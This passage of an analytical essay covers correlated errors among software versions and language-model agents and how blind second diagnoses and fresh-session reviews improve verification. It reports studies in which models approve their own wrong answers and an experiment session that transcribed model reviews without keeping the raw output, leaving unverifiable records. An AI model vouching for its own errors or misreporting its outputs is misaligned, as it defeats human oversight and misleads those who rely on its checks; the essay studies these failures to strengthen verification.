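Shared difficulty also increases the number of programs needed to reach a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty for programs that each fail 0.02% of the time, and calculated how many would have to vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but seventeen were needed under their model. They had no data to estimate the spread, so the example shows only how wrong the independence assumption could be.

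### Different methods and different evidence

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all programs as random draws from one population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>. The probability that a program from each method fails on the same random input is then

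E[*t*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*t*<sub>A</sub>]E[*t*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance that replaces the variance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all wrong diagnoses misjudge stored data and half misjudge timing. A reviewer who reads code approves 10% of the wrong data diagnoses and 50% of the wrong timing diagnoses. A reviewer who reads transaction records approves 50% of the wrong data diagnoses and 10% of the wrong timing diagnoses. Each approves 30% of wrong diagnoses overall. If their errors were independent, two such reviewers would both approve a wrong diagnosis 9% of the time. Two code readers both approve one 13% of the time, while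 one reviewer of each kind does so 5% of the time.

Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup> is never negative, E[*t*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>] can't exceed the average of E[*t*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>] and E[*t*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>]. So if a pair of A reviewers is as good as a pair of B reviewers, a mixed pair is at least as good as either.

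This applies when a wrong diagnosis gets through only if both reviewers approve it. Littlewood and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to majority voting, where three programs built by different methods can do worse than three built by the same method. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller did find one, but in data from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors.

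A different method may be too weak to help. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than method A, using one of each may be worse than using two of A. In the case with the floor, though, a different reviewer could be quite weak and still match a second copy of the first reviewer. Each copy approves 30% of all wrong diagnoses, but the second approves 71% of those the first let through. A second reviewer with wholly independent errors would therefore do just as well if it approved 71% of all wrong diagnoses.

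Adding copies of the same reviewer cannot get below the floor, but adding a reviewer with different evidence might. After five approvals in the invented case, the diagnosis is 93.9% likely to be right, and a sixth approval from the same kind of reviewer lowers this to 93.6%. Suppose the sixth reviewer instead checks the payment records and approves only 30% of wrong diagnoses, whether or not the other reviewers share the error. Its approval would raise the probability to 98.0%. One approval from each kind of reviewer would give 97.6%, which is higher than any number of approvals from copies could give.

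Those gains assume that the new reviewer's errors are independent of the others', which a difference in method or evidence doesn't guarantee. Littlewood and colleagues stress that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions and can't assume there is none. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers with separate blind spots, where any one verifier could reject an answer. This reduced the remaining error rate from 25% to 14% but took four calls per query. The simulation assumed the separate blind spots, so it isn't evidence that real models have them.

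## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure shared errors by giving the same task to several people or models that don't communicate. They count how often several fail together and compare that with the number expected if failures were independent. The best-known experiment of this kind used student programmers.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on each output. They asked students at two American universities to write part of a missile defence system without discussing it. The program had to check simulated radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs passed 200 random tests and then ran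 on a million more, with a reference program supplying the correct outputs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 joint failures, about a tenth of the actual number.

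About half of the faults involved more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a line, for example, a program can test whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

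Programs can share a fault and still rarely fail together. The cosine fault made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times. Programs can also fail together because of seemingly different errors. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that this sometimes happened in the same set of programs, because some inputs were difficult for several parts of the program.

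Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they described to a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested for ambiguities. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, and in a questionnaire they named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 1986 paper claimed only that independence had failed for this one program.

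### Coding agents on the same specification

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 23 models in five coding tools and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million-test run.

The agents' programs had 429 joint failures, against about 115 expected. That count understates the overlap, because a test counts once no matter how many programs fail it. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. This is only possible if 16 of the 21 had identical failures. Those 16 included programs in all three languages and from more than one tool.

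Most of the faults concerned two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents wrote programs that computed the circle through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports this only for a smaller group of faults. In that group, the specification allowed two ways of expressing an angle, which gave different results after rounding. The circle fault is a mistake in geometry, like the students' faults. Knight and Leveson printed the specification in their paper, so some models may have seen it, or programs written for it, during training.

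Voting still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide each test. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. The fall in the average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs could easily outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their members belonged to the 16.

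### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They prompted the models with a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning or a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

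To find out whether two programs fail together more than chance would give, the researchers count the tests that each one fails. If one program fails *F*<sub>1</sub> of *T* tests and the other fails *F*<sub>2</sub>, the expected number of joint failures under independence is

*F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> / *T*.

If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests would share 0.9 failures on average. The researchers express the difference between the actual and expected numbers of shared failures in standard deviations, so two programs that fail the same three tests score 3.0. The average across all pairs of faulty programs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

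Most of the difference between those two averages probably comes from the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the overlap is equally strong. Converted to correlations, the two averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

The baseline assumes that every test is equally hard, so the uneven difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described is enough to push programs above it. The scores therefore show that the programs fail together, but not why.

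Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting. A single program had a 0.88 probability of passing every test for a problem, and voting among five programs raised it to 0.91. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures, which imply that only about 68% of the retained programs were fully correct, so the calculation may weight problems differently or leave out some tests.) The researchers then divided this gain by the gain they calculated voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently.

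| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Any combination | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt, though the benefit depended on which models were used. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five programs. But no pair did better than the best model, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time alone, compared with 97% for the strongest pair.

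The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, the task was to work out how values on a grid connect. 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the layout. A pipeline that compared only which tests these programs failed would overestimate how much they differed.

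### When two models are both wrong

Multiple-choice questions can show whether two models gave the same wrong answer, which pass-or-fail tests of programs can't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by HuggingFace. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

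When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average did so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Lineage mattered more in the HuggingFace data, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6, while a one-standard-deviation rise in both models' accuracy added 5.

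Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, but a selection effect could produce the same pattern. An accurate model answers the easy questions correctly, so its errors are mostly on questions where one wrong option is very tempting or the answer key is wrong. Two accurate models could make the same errors even if nothing in their training connected them.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, because people and models alike find some wrong options more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Shared errors still exceeded the baseline, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess. The baseline accounts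 for some wrong options being more tempting, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose models whose errors overlap less. They compressed pairs of open-ended answers to measure how many patterns the texts shared beyond their mix of characters. The excess overlap in errors was 0.086 for the pairs that shared the least and 0.167 for those that shared the most. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference on its own. The correlation is modest, and they haven't tested it on agents with tools.

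Other recent results also show that models from different developers can make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of the strongest judge models had an average correlation of 0.42 across developers on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Strong and weaker models shared fewer errors with each other than with models in their own group. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

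*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls the resulting danger "monoculture collapse" and warns that when models fail together, their agreement looks like corroboration to a human supervisor. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign, and adding other kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules. The explainer cites the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues as evidence, so it isn't independent support. Its suggestion to vary prompts looks weak, because Nogueira and colleagues measured only a small effect from doing so.

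### A majority of fifteen on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access or other tools. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% appears to describe whole groups of models, so it isn't comparable with the 60% for pairs on Helm.

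The 15 models averaged only 74.6% accuracy, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. It lost to the top four partly because it gave the weakest models an equal vote. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but it would help a team that doesn't know which model is best. A team that does know would do better to use that model alone.

Shared errors still cost the majority a great deal. If each model had been right 74.6% of the time independently of the others, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) derives how far such losses can go. Suppose every model has error rate *α*, and one common factor gives their tendencies to err a correlation of *ρ*. Then even an unlimited number of models leaves the majority with an error rate of

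Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With the average error rate of the Colombian test, a correlation of about 0.43 would put this limit at 15.7%, the same as the majority's actual error rate. This is only a rough comparison, because the real models differed in accuracy and there were only 15 of them.

A vote among models can also beat the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best group of five models scored 92.5% by voting, and the best single model scored 90.0%. The group included a very small model, whose errors evidently differed enough from the others' to make its vote useful. But the researchers chose the group by its score on the same 359 questions, so the gain is likely to be smaller on new ones.

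### What could cause the overlap

Models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data, or because one developer built them from a common base model. The task may also be ambiguous or hard for all models. These studies can separate some explanations better than others.

Shared lineage is the easiest explanation to test, since researchers can compare pairs of models within and across families. It seems to matter, but it can't explain most of the overlap in errors. Voting helped much less with programs from a single model than with programs from several, but even the mixed groups lost more than half of the possible gain. On estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and detected no difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

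Manrique and colleagues argue that how similarly two models answer depends more on their ability than on their lineage, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure also counts agreement on right answers. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so this grouping is weak evidence about shared errors.

Ambiguity causes some shared failures, as with the angles in the missile program, but the models' programs also failed together on the contest problems, which had precise specifications and a single correct behaviour. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much either, at least on the estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of those questions as possibly having the wrong answer, and removing them hardly changed the models' average errors.

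The remaining explanations are shared training data and intrinsic difficulty, which none of these studies can separate. Knight and Leveson's students did not share a training set as language models do, so difficulty alone may be enough to make separate workers fail together, though the students had presumably learned from similar textbooks. To measure the effect of training data, researchers would need models of similar ability trained on separate collections of text.

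Some questions are hard only because the models lack the necessary information. Two of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another was about a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Without the payment records, the shop's reviewers also lack the information they need.

### From test questions to a diagnosis

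None of these studies measures how often separate agents blame the same wrong cause for a bug. Their tasks have known answers, and the multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong answers. A real bug has many possible wrong explanations. Two agents would seldom choose the same one by chance, but they might often do so because it seems the most plausible, as the stale cache did in the shop.

Forecasting resembles diagnosis in that the models can't look up the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. High correlations don't necessarily mean that the models share a misconception, because two models that both give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whatever happens.

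These experiments also had the models work separately from the original task, so the measured overlaps leave out the effect of a shared premise.

Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because real software is more ambiguous and has more dependencies. They expect models that fail together on clear, self-contained tasks to do so at least as much elsewhere. In diagnosis, however, open-ended work may give agents more chances to reach different conclusions, provided that they start from the complaint and can look for their own evidence. An agent investigating a bug chooses which files to read and which commands to run, and even two attempts by one model can search in different places, as they did with the ZooKeeper bugs.

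## Diagnosing a second time without seeing the first answer

Everything in the shop's pipeline depended on one diagnosis. One safeguard is to have a second agent diagnose the problem before planning starts, without seeing the first agent's conclusion.

1. The second agent receives the complaints, the code, the logs and the payment records, but not the first diagnosis or anything based on it.
2. It returns its own diagnosis, including how the fault leads to the symptom.
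3. The pipeline compares the two diagnoses.
4. If they differ, the pipeline stops, and an agent or a person looks for an observation that would tell them apart.

The evidence in the first step has to be raw, because the first agent's choice of files could reveal its diagnosis. A second agent that received only the complaints and the caching code would probably blame the cache too.

The comparison has to cover the mechanism as well as the component at fault. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by AI agents to trace deliberately injected faults through a ticket-booking system made of many services. Even when the agents named the right service, their accounts of how the fault had spread were incomplete. The best average score for these successful runs was 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the reported links between services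 match the real ones. In the shop, two agents might both blame the charging step, one because of the cache and the other because of the retry. Comparing only component names would count that as agreement.

### Why this is different from a review

If a second agent reads the stale-cache diagnosis first, it will probably check only whether a stale cache could have caused the failure. Without that diagnosis, it has to find its own explanation and may start by looking somewhere else.

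In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a model's review of its own answer can be worth little. They tested six open-weight models that can read images, each with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged its answer in a new session where it saw the image, the question and the answer.

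On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The study's averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so an approval raised the odds of an answer being right by only about 15%.

In a smaller experiment with one of the models, Phi-4, the researchers took 255 answers it had accepted and asked it to judge a rival answer to the same question. It also accepted the rival in 187 cases (73.3%). In 68 of the pairs, one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them.

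The models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They estimated that the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when a model judged its own wrong answer, after adjusting for differences in how readily models accept answers and how easy errors are to accept. If the odds tripled, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept three quarters of its own.

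Part of this is a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In a follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones on average, but three of the six models showed practically no difference or a stronger preference for right ones. One of those three was MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio.

### Why agreement is the weak outcome

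Hiding the first answer removes its direct influence, but the second agent can still make the same mistake. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

A more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers gives a slightly lower figure. The models repeated the error in 75.7% of cases, gave the right answer in 8.3%, and a different or unclear answer in 16.0%.

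A disagreement is therefore more informative than an agreement. On one of the five datasets, the researchers withdrew a model's approval of its own answer whenever a blind second answer differed. By my calculation from the study's error rates, this removed about 10.5% of the approvals of wrong answers and 4.5% of the approvals of right ones. An agreement thus raised the odds that an approved answer was right by about 7%, while a disagreement cut them by more than half.

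The second attempt in that test was hardly independent, because the same model answered the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. More attempts of this kind are unlikely to help. In another comparison, the researchers had each model solve the question nine times at temperature zero and approved the original answer if enough attempts agreed with it. This procedure approved 99.6% of wrong answers, though the comparison covers fewer than half of the cases because the methods often failed to return a verdict.

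When two diagnoses disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the detailed count, only 125 of the 365 second answers that avoided the original error were right, so a pipeline that adopted the second answer would often replace one mistake with another. The second diagnosis is more useful as a competing hypothesis, because it shows what the pipeline still has to find out.

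### Contrast, measure and bind

Jin and colleagues built a method, MirageCheck, on this idea. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, using that same model in separate sessions that each receive different information.

The model first solves the question again without seeing the original answer, to produce a rival answer. In the *contrast* step, it receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to distinguish them. In the *measure* step, it receives the image and that question but neither answer, and records an observation, which the system then freezes. In the *bind* step, the model receives the frozen observation and the two answers in random order, with no indication of which came first, and chooses the answer the observation supports. If it chooses the rival, the system withdraws the original approval.

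The table shows results on the same dataset as the calculation above. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a reviewer that approves everything scores 50%.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges its own answer | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| The same, but a differing blind answer withdraws approval | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
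| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck rejected twice as many right answers as the ordinary check, but it was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy rose to 64.2%, whereas withdrawing approvals at random would have moved it towards 50%.

MirageCheck also withdrew far more approvals than the blind second answer did on its own. The published description doesn't fully explain this, because the contrast step has nothing to tell apart when the second answer repeats the first. MirageCheck made an average of 9.17 model requests per case, more than the steps above seem to need, so the full procedure may find rival diagnoses in some other way.

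Across all five datasets, false acceptance fell from 71.0% to between 40% and 45%, depending on which of the study's averages one uses. Balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to about 60%, but it didn't improve on the hardest dataset.

The contrast step mattered most. On a subset of one dataset, removing it brought false acceptance back up from 53.0% to 72.4%. Letting the model see the two answers while it examined the image raised false acceptance by only 3 points.

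Another experiment tested whether any extra information helps, or only information that can settle the question. Five models judged claims such as "the marked region is in the left half of the image". They returned a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no help, 44.3% when given the region's vertical position, which is true but irrelevant to left and right, and 57.3% when given its horizontal position. Only the horizontal position helped. Even then, 57.3% is a poor result for models that had practically been told the answer, which shows how weak they are at using evidence.

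Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds of feedback. With ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but didn't lead to better answers.

### How far this applies to software

The percentages shouldn't be applied to a bug-fixing pipeline. The models were small, and the study didn't test whether larger ones repeat their errors as often. Medical images also seem to be an especially hard case. In a sample comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on them than on ordinary images.

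Two software agents may differ more often than two attempts at the same image, because a coding agent chooses which files to open and which commands to run, whereas both attempts at an image start from all of it. In the ZooKeeper bugs, one different search term led the same model to a different cause. A coding agent can also create new evidence by running the program, while the image models could only look at the image again.

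Separate runs can still produce correlated errors. When one model wrote a test and a fix in separate runs, both were wrong about 1.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Two agents may also start from the same explanation if the complaint strongly suggests it. In the double-charge case, a second agent might well find the cache first too, unless the payment records lead it elsewhere.

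The finding most likely to apply to software is that a check works better when it looks for a fact on which two explanations differ. An observation that both explanations predict gives no reason to prefer either one, regardless of the model's size or whether the task involves images.

### A discriminating test for the double charges

Suppose the second agent blames the retry after a timeout. The pipeline now has two competing diagnoses and needs an observation that can distinguish them. It should record what each diagnosis predicts before making that observation, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards.

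One way is to simulate the timeout. A stand-in for the payment provider accepts the first charge but holds back its confirmation for more than ten seconds. The program reads the order status directly from the database, so the cache can't affect the result. The customer should be charged once if the stale cache is the only fault, and twice if the retry is at fault.

In the simulation, the stand-in has to accept the payment before it stops responding. If it dropped the first request instead, the retry would produce the only charge, and the test would wrongly rule out the retry as the cause.

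| Observation | Prediction if the stale cache is the cause | Prediction if the retry is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Charges when the test forces a stale status after a completed payment | Two | Two |
| Charges when the provider accepts the payment but confirms late, with the status read from the database | One | Two |
| Status in the database when a customer's second charge went out | "Paid" | "Unpaid" |
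| Time between a customer's two charge requests | Varies | About ten seconds |

The first row is the test that the shop's agent actually wrote. It doesn't distinguish between the possible faults, because the old code charges twice when the status is stale, whichever fault affected the customers who complained. The test in the second row does distinguish between them, and its simulated timeout produces two charges. Running it would therefore show, before any agent had written the refresh, that refreshing the status isn't enough.

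The simulation shows what the program can do, but only the last two rows, which come from the payment records, show what happened to these customers. Those rows can also help rule out or support a third explanation, such as customers pressing the payment button twice. The database could still show "unpaid" in that case, but the gap between the requests would vary instead of being about ten seconds each time. In this example, querying the records also takes less work than building the simulation, so it makes sense to do it first. The simulation is still worth building because the pipeline can use it later to test the repair.

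### Keeping rival causes open during diagnosis

A pipeline can also make the search for rival causes part of the diagnosis. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that does this for mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults. One part interviews the user and proposes a cause. Another lists possible causes from the problem description alone, then updates the list with the user's answers. The interviewing part never sees the list.

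If the two parts name different components, a third part asks a question whose answer should depend on which component is at fault. In the study's example, a water pump sometimes fails to start. One part names the pressure switch and the other a worn starting capacitor, so the system asks whether the motor hums or stays silent. A hum counts against the switch, because it means the motor is getting power. If the two parts agree, the system looks for a specific rival cause that no answer has yet tested against the agreed one before stopping.

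Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with a language model playing the user. Another automatic evaluation scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for naming the right part of the machine. The system averaged 79.2, against 72.8 for the same model when it simply reasoned and asked questions. The system also asked more questions per case, 5.2 instead of 3.7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the advantage was about the same size with two other models.

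The questions that challenge a leading cause seem to account for much of the gain. Without them, the score fell to 74.0. Producing more candidates didn't help. A method that explored many lines of reasoning listed 21 possible causes per case, compared with the system's 9, but scored only 61.5. It often listed a good diagnosis but failed to choose it.

The system also resisted planted errors fairly well in a small test. The researchers added a plausible but wrong guess by the user to ten cases, and the system adopted the guess in two of them.

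The second diagnosis is only partly blind because both parts read the same conversation, which is shaped by the interviewing part's questions. The system also keeps the interviewing part's diagnosis unless cited evidence favours the other. A separate investigation would share less with the first, but it would take more work and might ask the user the same questions twice.

### Checking the links in a diagnosis

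Lu and colleagues examined 154 failed runs in which one agent framework blamed the wrong service, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with a Qwen model. In 54.0% of the Sonnet failures and 68.3% of the Qwen failures, the agent claimed that a fault had passed from one service to another without checking the calls between them. In 26.0% and 51.9%, respectively, it never compared the incident with normal operation, so it could mistake an anomaly that predated the incident for the fault. The researchers coded only failed runs, so these percentages don't show how often successful runs skip the same checks.

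The researchers then built DiagGuard, a prototype that adds two defences to a diagnosing agent, one meant to tie its reasoning to the evidence and the other to verify its conclusion. Across two further benchmarks, two models and six agent frameworks, DiagGuard raised the share of incidents in which the agent named the right service by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. It helped in every combination tested, but one of the benchmarks had only 57 cases. The ends of the range equal 2 and 20 of those 57 cases, so the smallest gain may be only two more correct diagnoses.

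In the same study, one investigation cost about $0.21 with Qwen and $4.64 with Sonnet at February 2026 prices, and the agent found the right service in 79.2% and 90.0% of cases, respectively. A blind second investigation would cost roughly the same again. It isn't clear that letting the first agent search for longer could replace a second investigation. Failed runs with Qwen already took more rounds than successful ones (50.7 compared with 43.1), although harder faults may explain both the length and the failure.

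### Evidence that doesn't depend on a second opinion

The descriptions that Smytzek and colleagues added to bug reports come from running the program, not from a model's judgment. Their tool compares failing and passing tests and lists up to ten points where the failing runs behave differently, in the order they occur. They call this list a cause chain but don't claim that each point causes the next.

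The chain's benefit evidently didn't come from pointing at the cause. In 45% of the 300 bugs, no part of the chain was in a file that the developers changed to fix the bug. Repair agents still gained almost as much on those bugs as on the others (20.7 versus 23.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5). When the researchers reduced the chain to a list of code locations, the two agents they tested kept only 9% and 12% of the gain. With the full list in random order, they kept 40% and 37%.

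Smytzek and colleagues conclude that the agents benefited from learning how the failing run differs from normal ones, including in its values and branches. A second investigator could therefore help the pipeline by supplying facts that any diagnosis has to explain, even without naming a cause. Comparing program runs doesn't involve a language model, so the comparison can't share a model's blind spots. The comparison took a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug, but the repair agents then needed fewer attempts and less text for each success. With Haiku, the model cost per resolved bug fell from $0.85 to $0.49, not counting the machine time.

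The comparison depends on a test that reproduces the real failure, as the developers' tests did in the study. If the shop's pipeline used its stale-cache test instead, the chain would accurately describe how a stale status leads to a second charge but would not mention the timeout.

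## What a reviewer should be shown

A reviewer has to see the work it is judging, so it can't work as blindly as a second investigator. The pipeline's designers still have to decide what else to show it. The author's reasoning can bias a reviewer, but a reviewer given too little context can miss errors. In the shop, the reviewing agent had only the plan and the code, which matched. Seeing the diagnosing agent's reasoning might have made the stale-cache explanation even more convincing. But without the complaints or the payment records, the reviewer had nothing that could contradict the plan.

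### Reviewing in a fresh session

In fresh-context review, the reviewer works in a new session without the conversation or reasoning behind the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

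The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched one.

| Reviewer | What it had | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
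| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session worked better than reviewing a second time in the same session, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.004). It also worked slightly better than a single self-review, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26).

These are corrected results. The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session ranked first in all three runs, but it ranked first only in run 1, the only run that version had tested. When Song later reused the records, 92% of the finding descriptions in the third self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output, so he excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single self-review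 significant, so the exclusion weakens the case for Song's own method.

The remaining records are also hard to trust. The session that ran the experiment transcribed the reviews into structured files without keeping the raw output, and Song describes the other runs as unverified. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have lowered the fresh reviewers' scores, though reviewing in English may also have helped them. The study supports only the modest recommendation that if a team wants a second review, it is better to run it in a new session.

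The paper also shows what fresh reviewers can miss. Separate sessions reviewed the manuscript and found 15 errors, then 10 more in its references. But the published version still contained the false claim about the three runs and credited figures to another paper that doesn't contain them. A reviewer would probably have needed the run records and the cited paper, as well as the manuscript, to catch those mistakes.

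### Errors that only the conversation reveals

Starting a new session and deciding what it may read are separate choices. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested the effect of what the new session may read. The model in the title is Google's method for designing software with AI. A long session, the "elephant", drafts a design with a developer, and new sessions, the "goldfish", review the document without seeing the conversation.

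A reviewer who sees only the design can tell whether it makes sense to a newcomer, but a clear design may still be the wrong one. In one of Farrag's examples, the developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design says five minutes. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request can explain exactly when a command expires and still approve the design.

Farrag used a model to plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Three were omissions of a decision the developer had made, three contradicted a requirement stated only in an accompanying conversation, and three were visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events next to a list of twelve. A separate session wrote each conversation, usually about 2,000 words long. A Claude Opus model then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it, always in a new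 session.

| Kind of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
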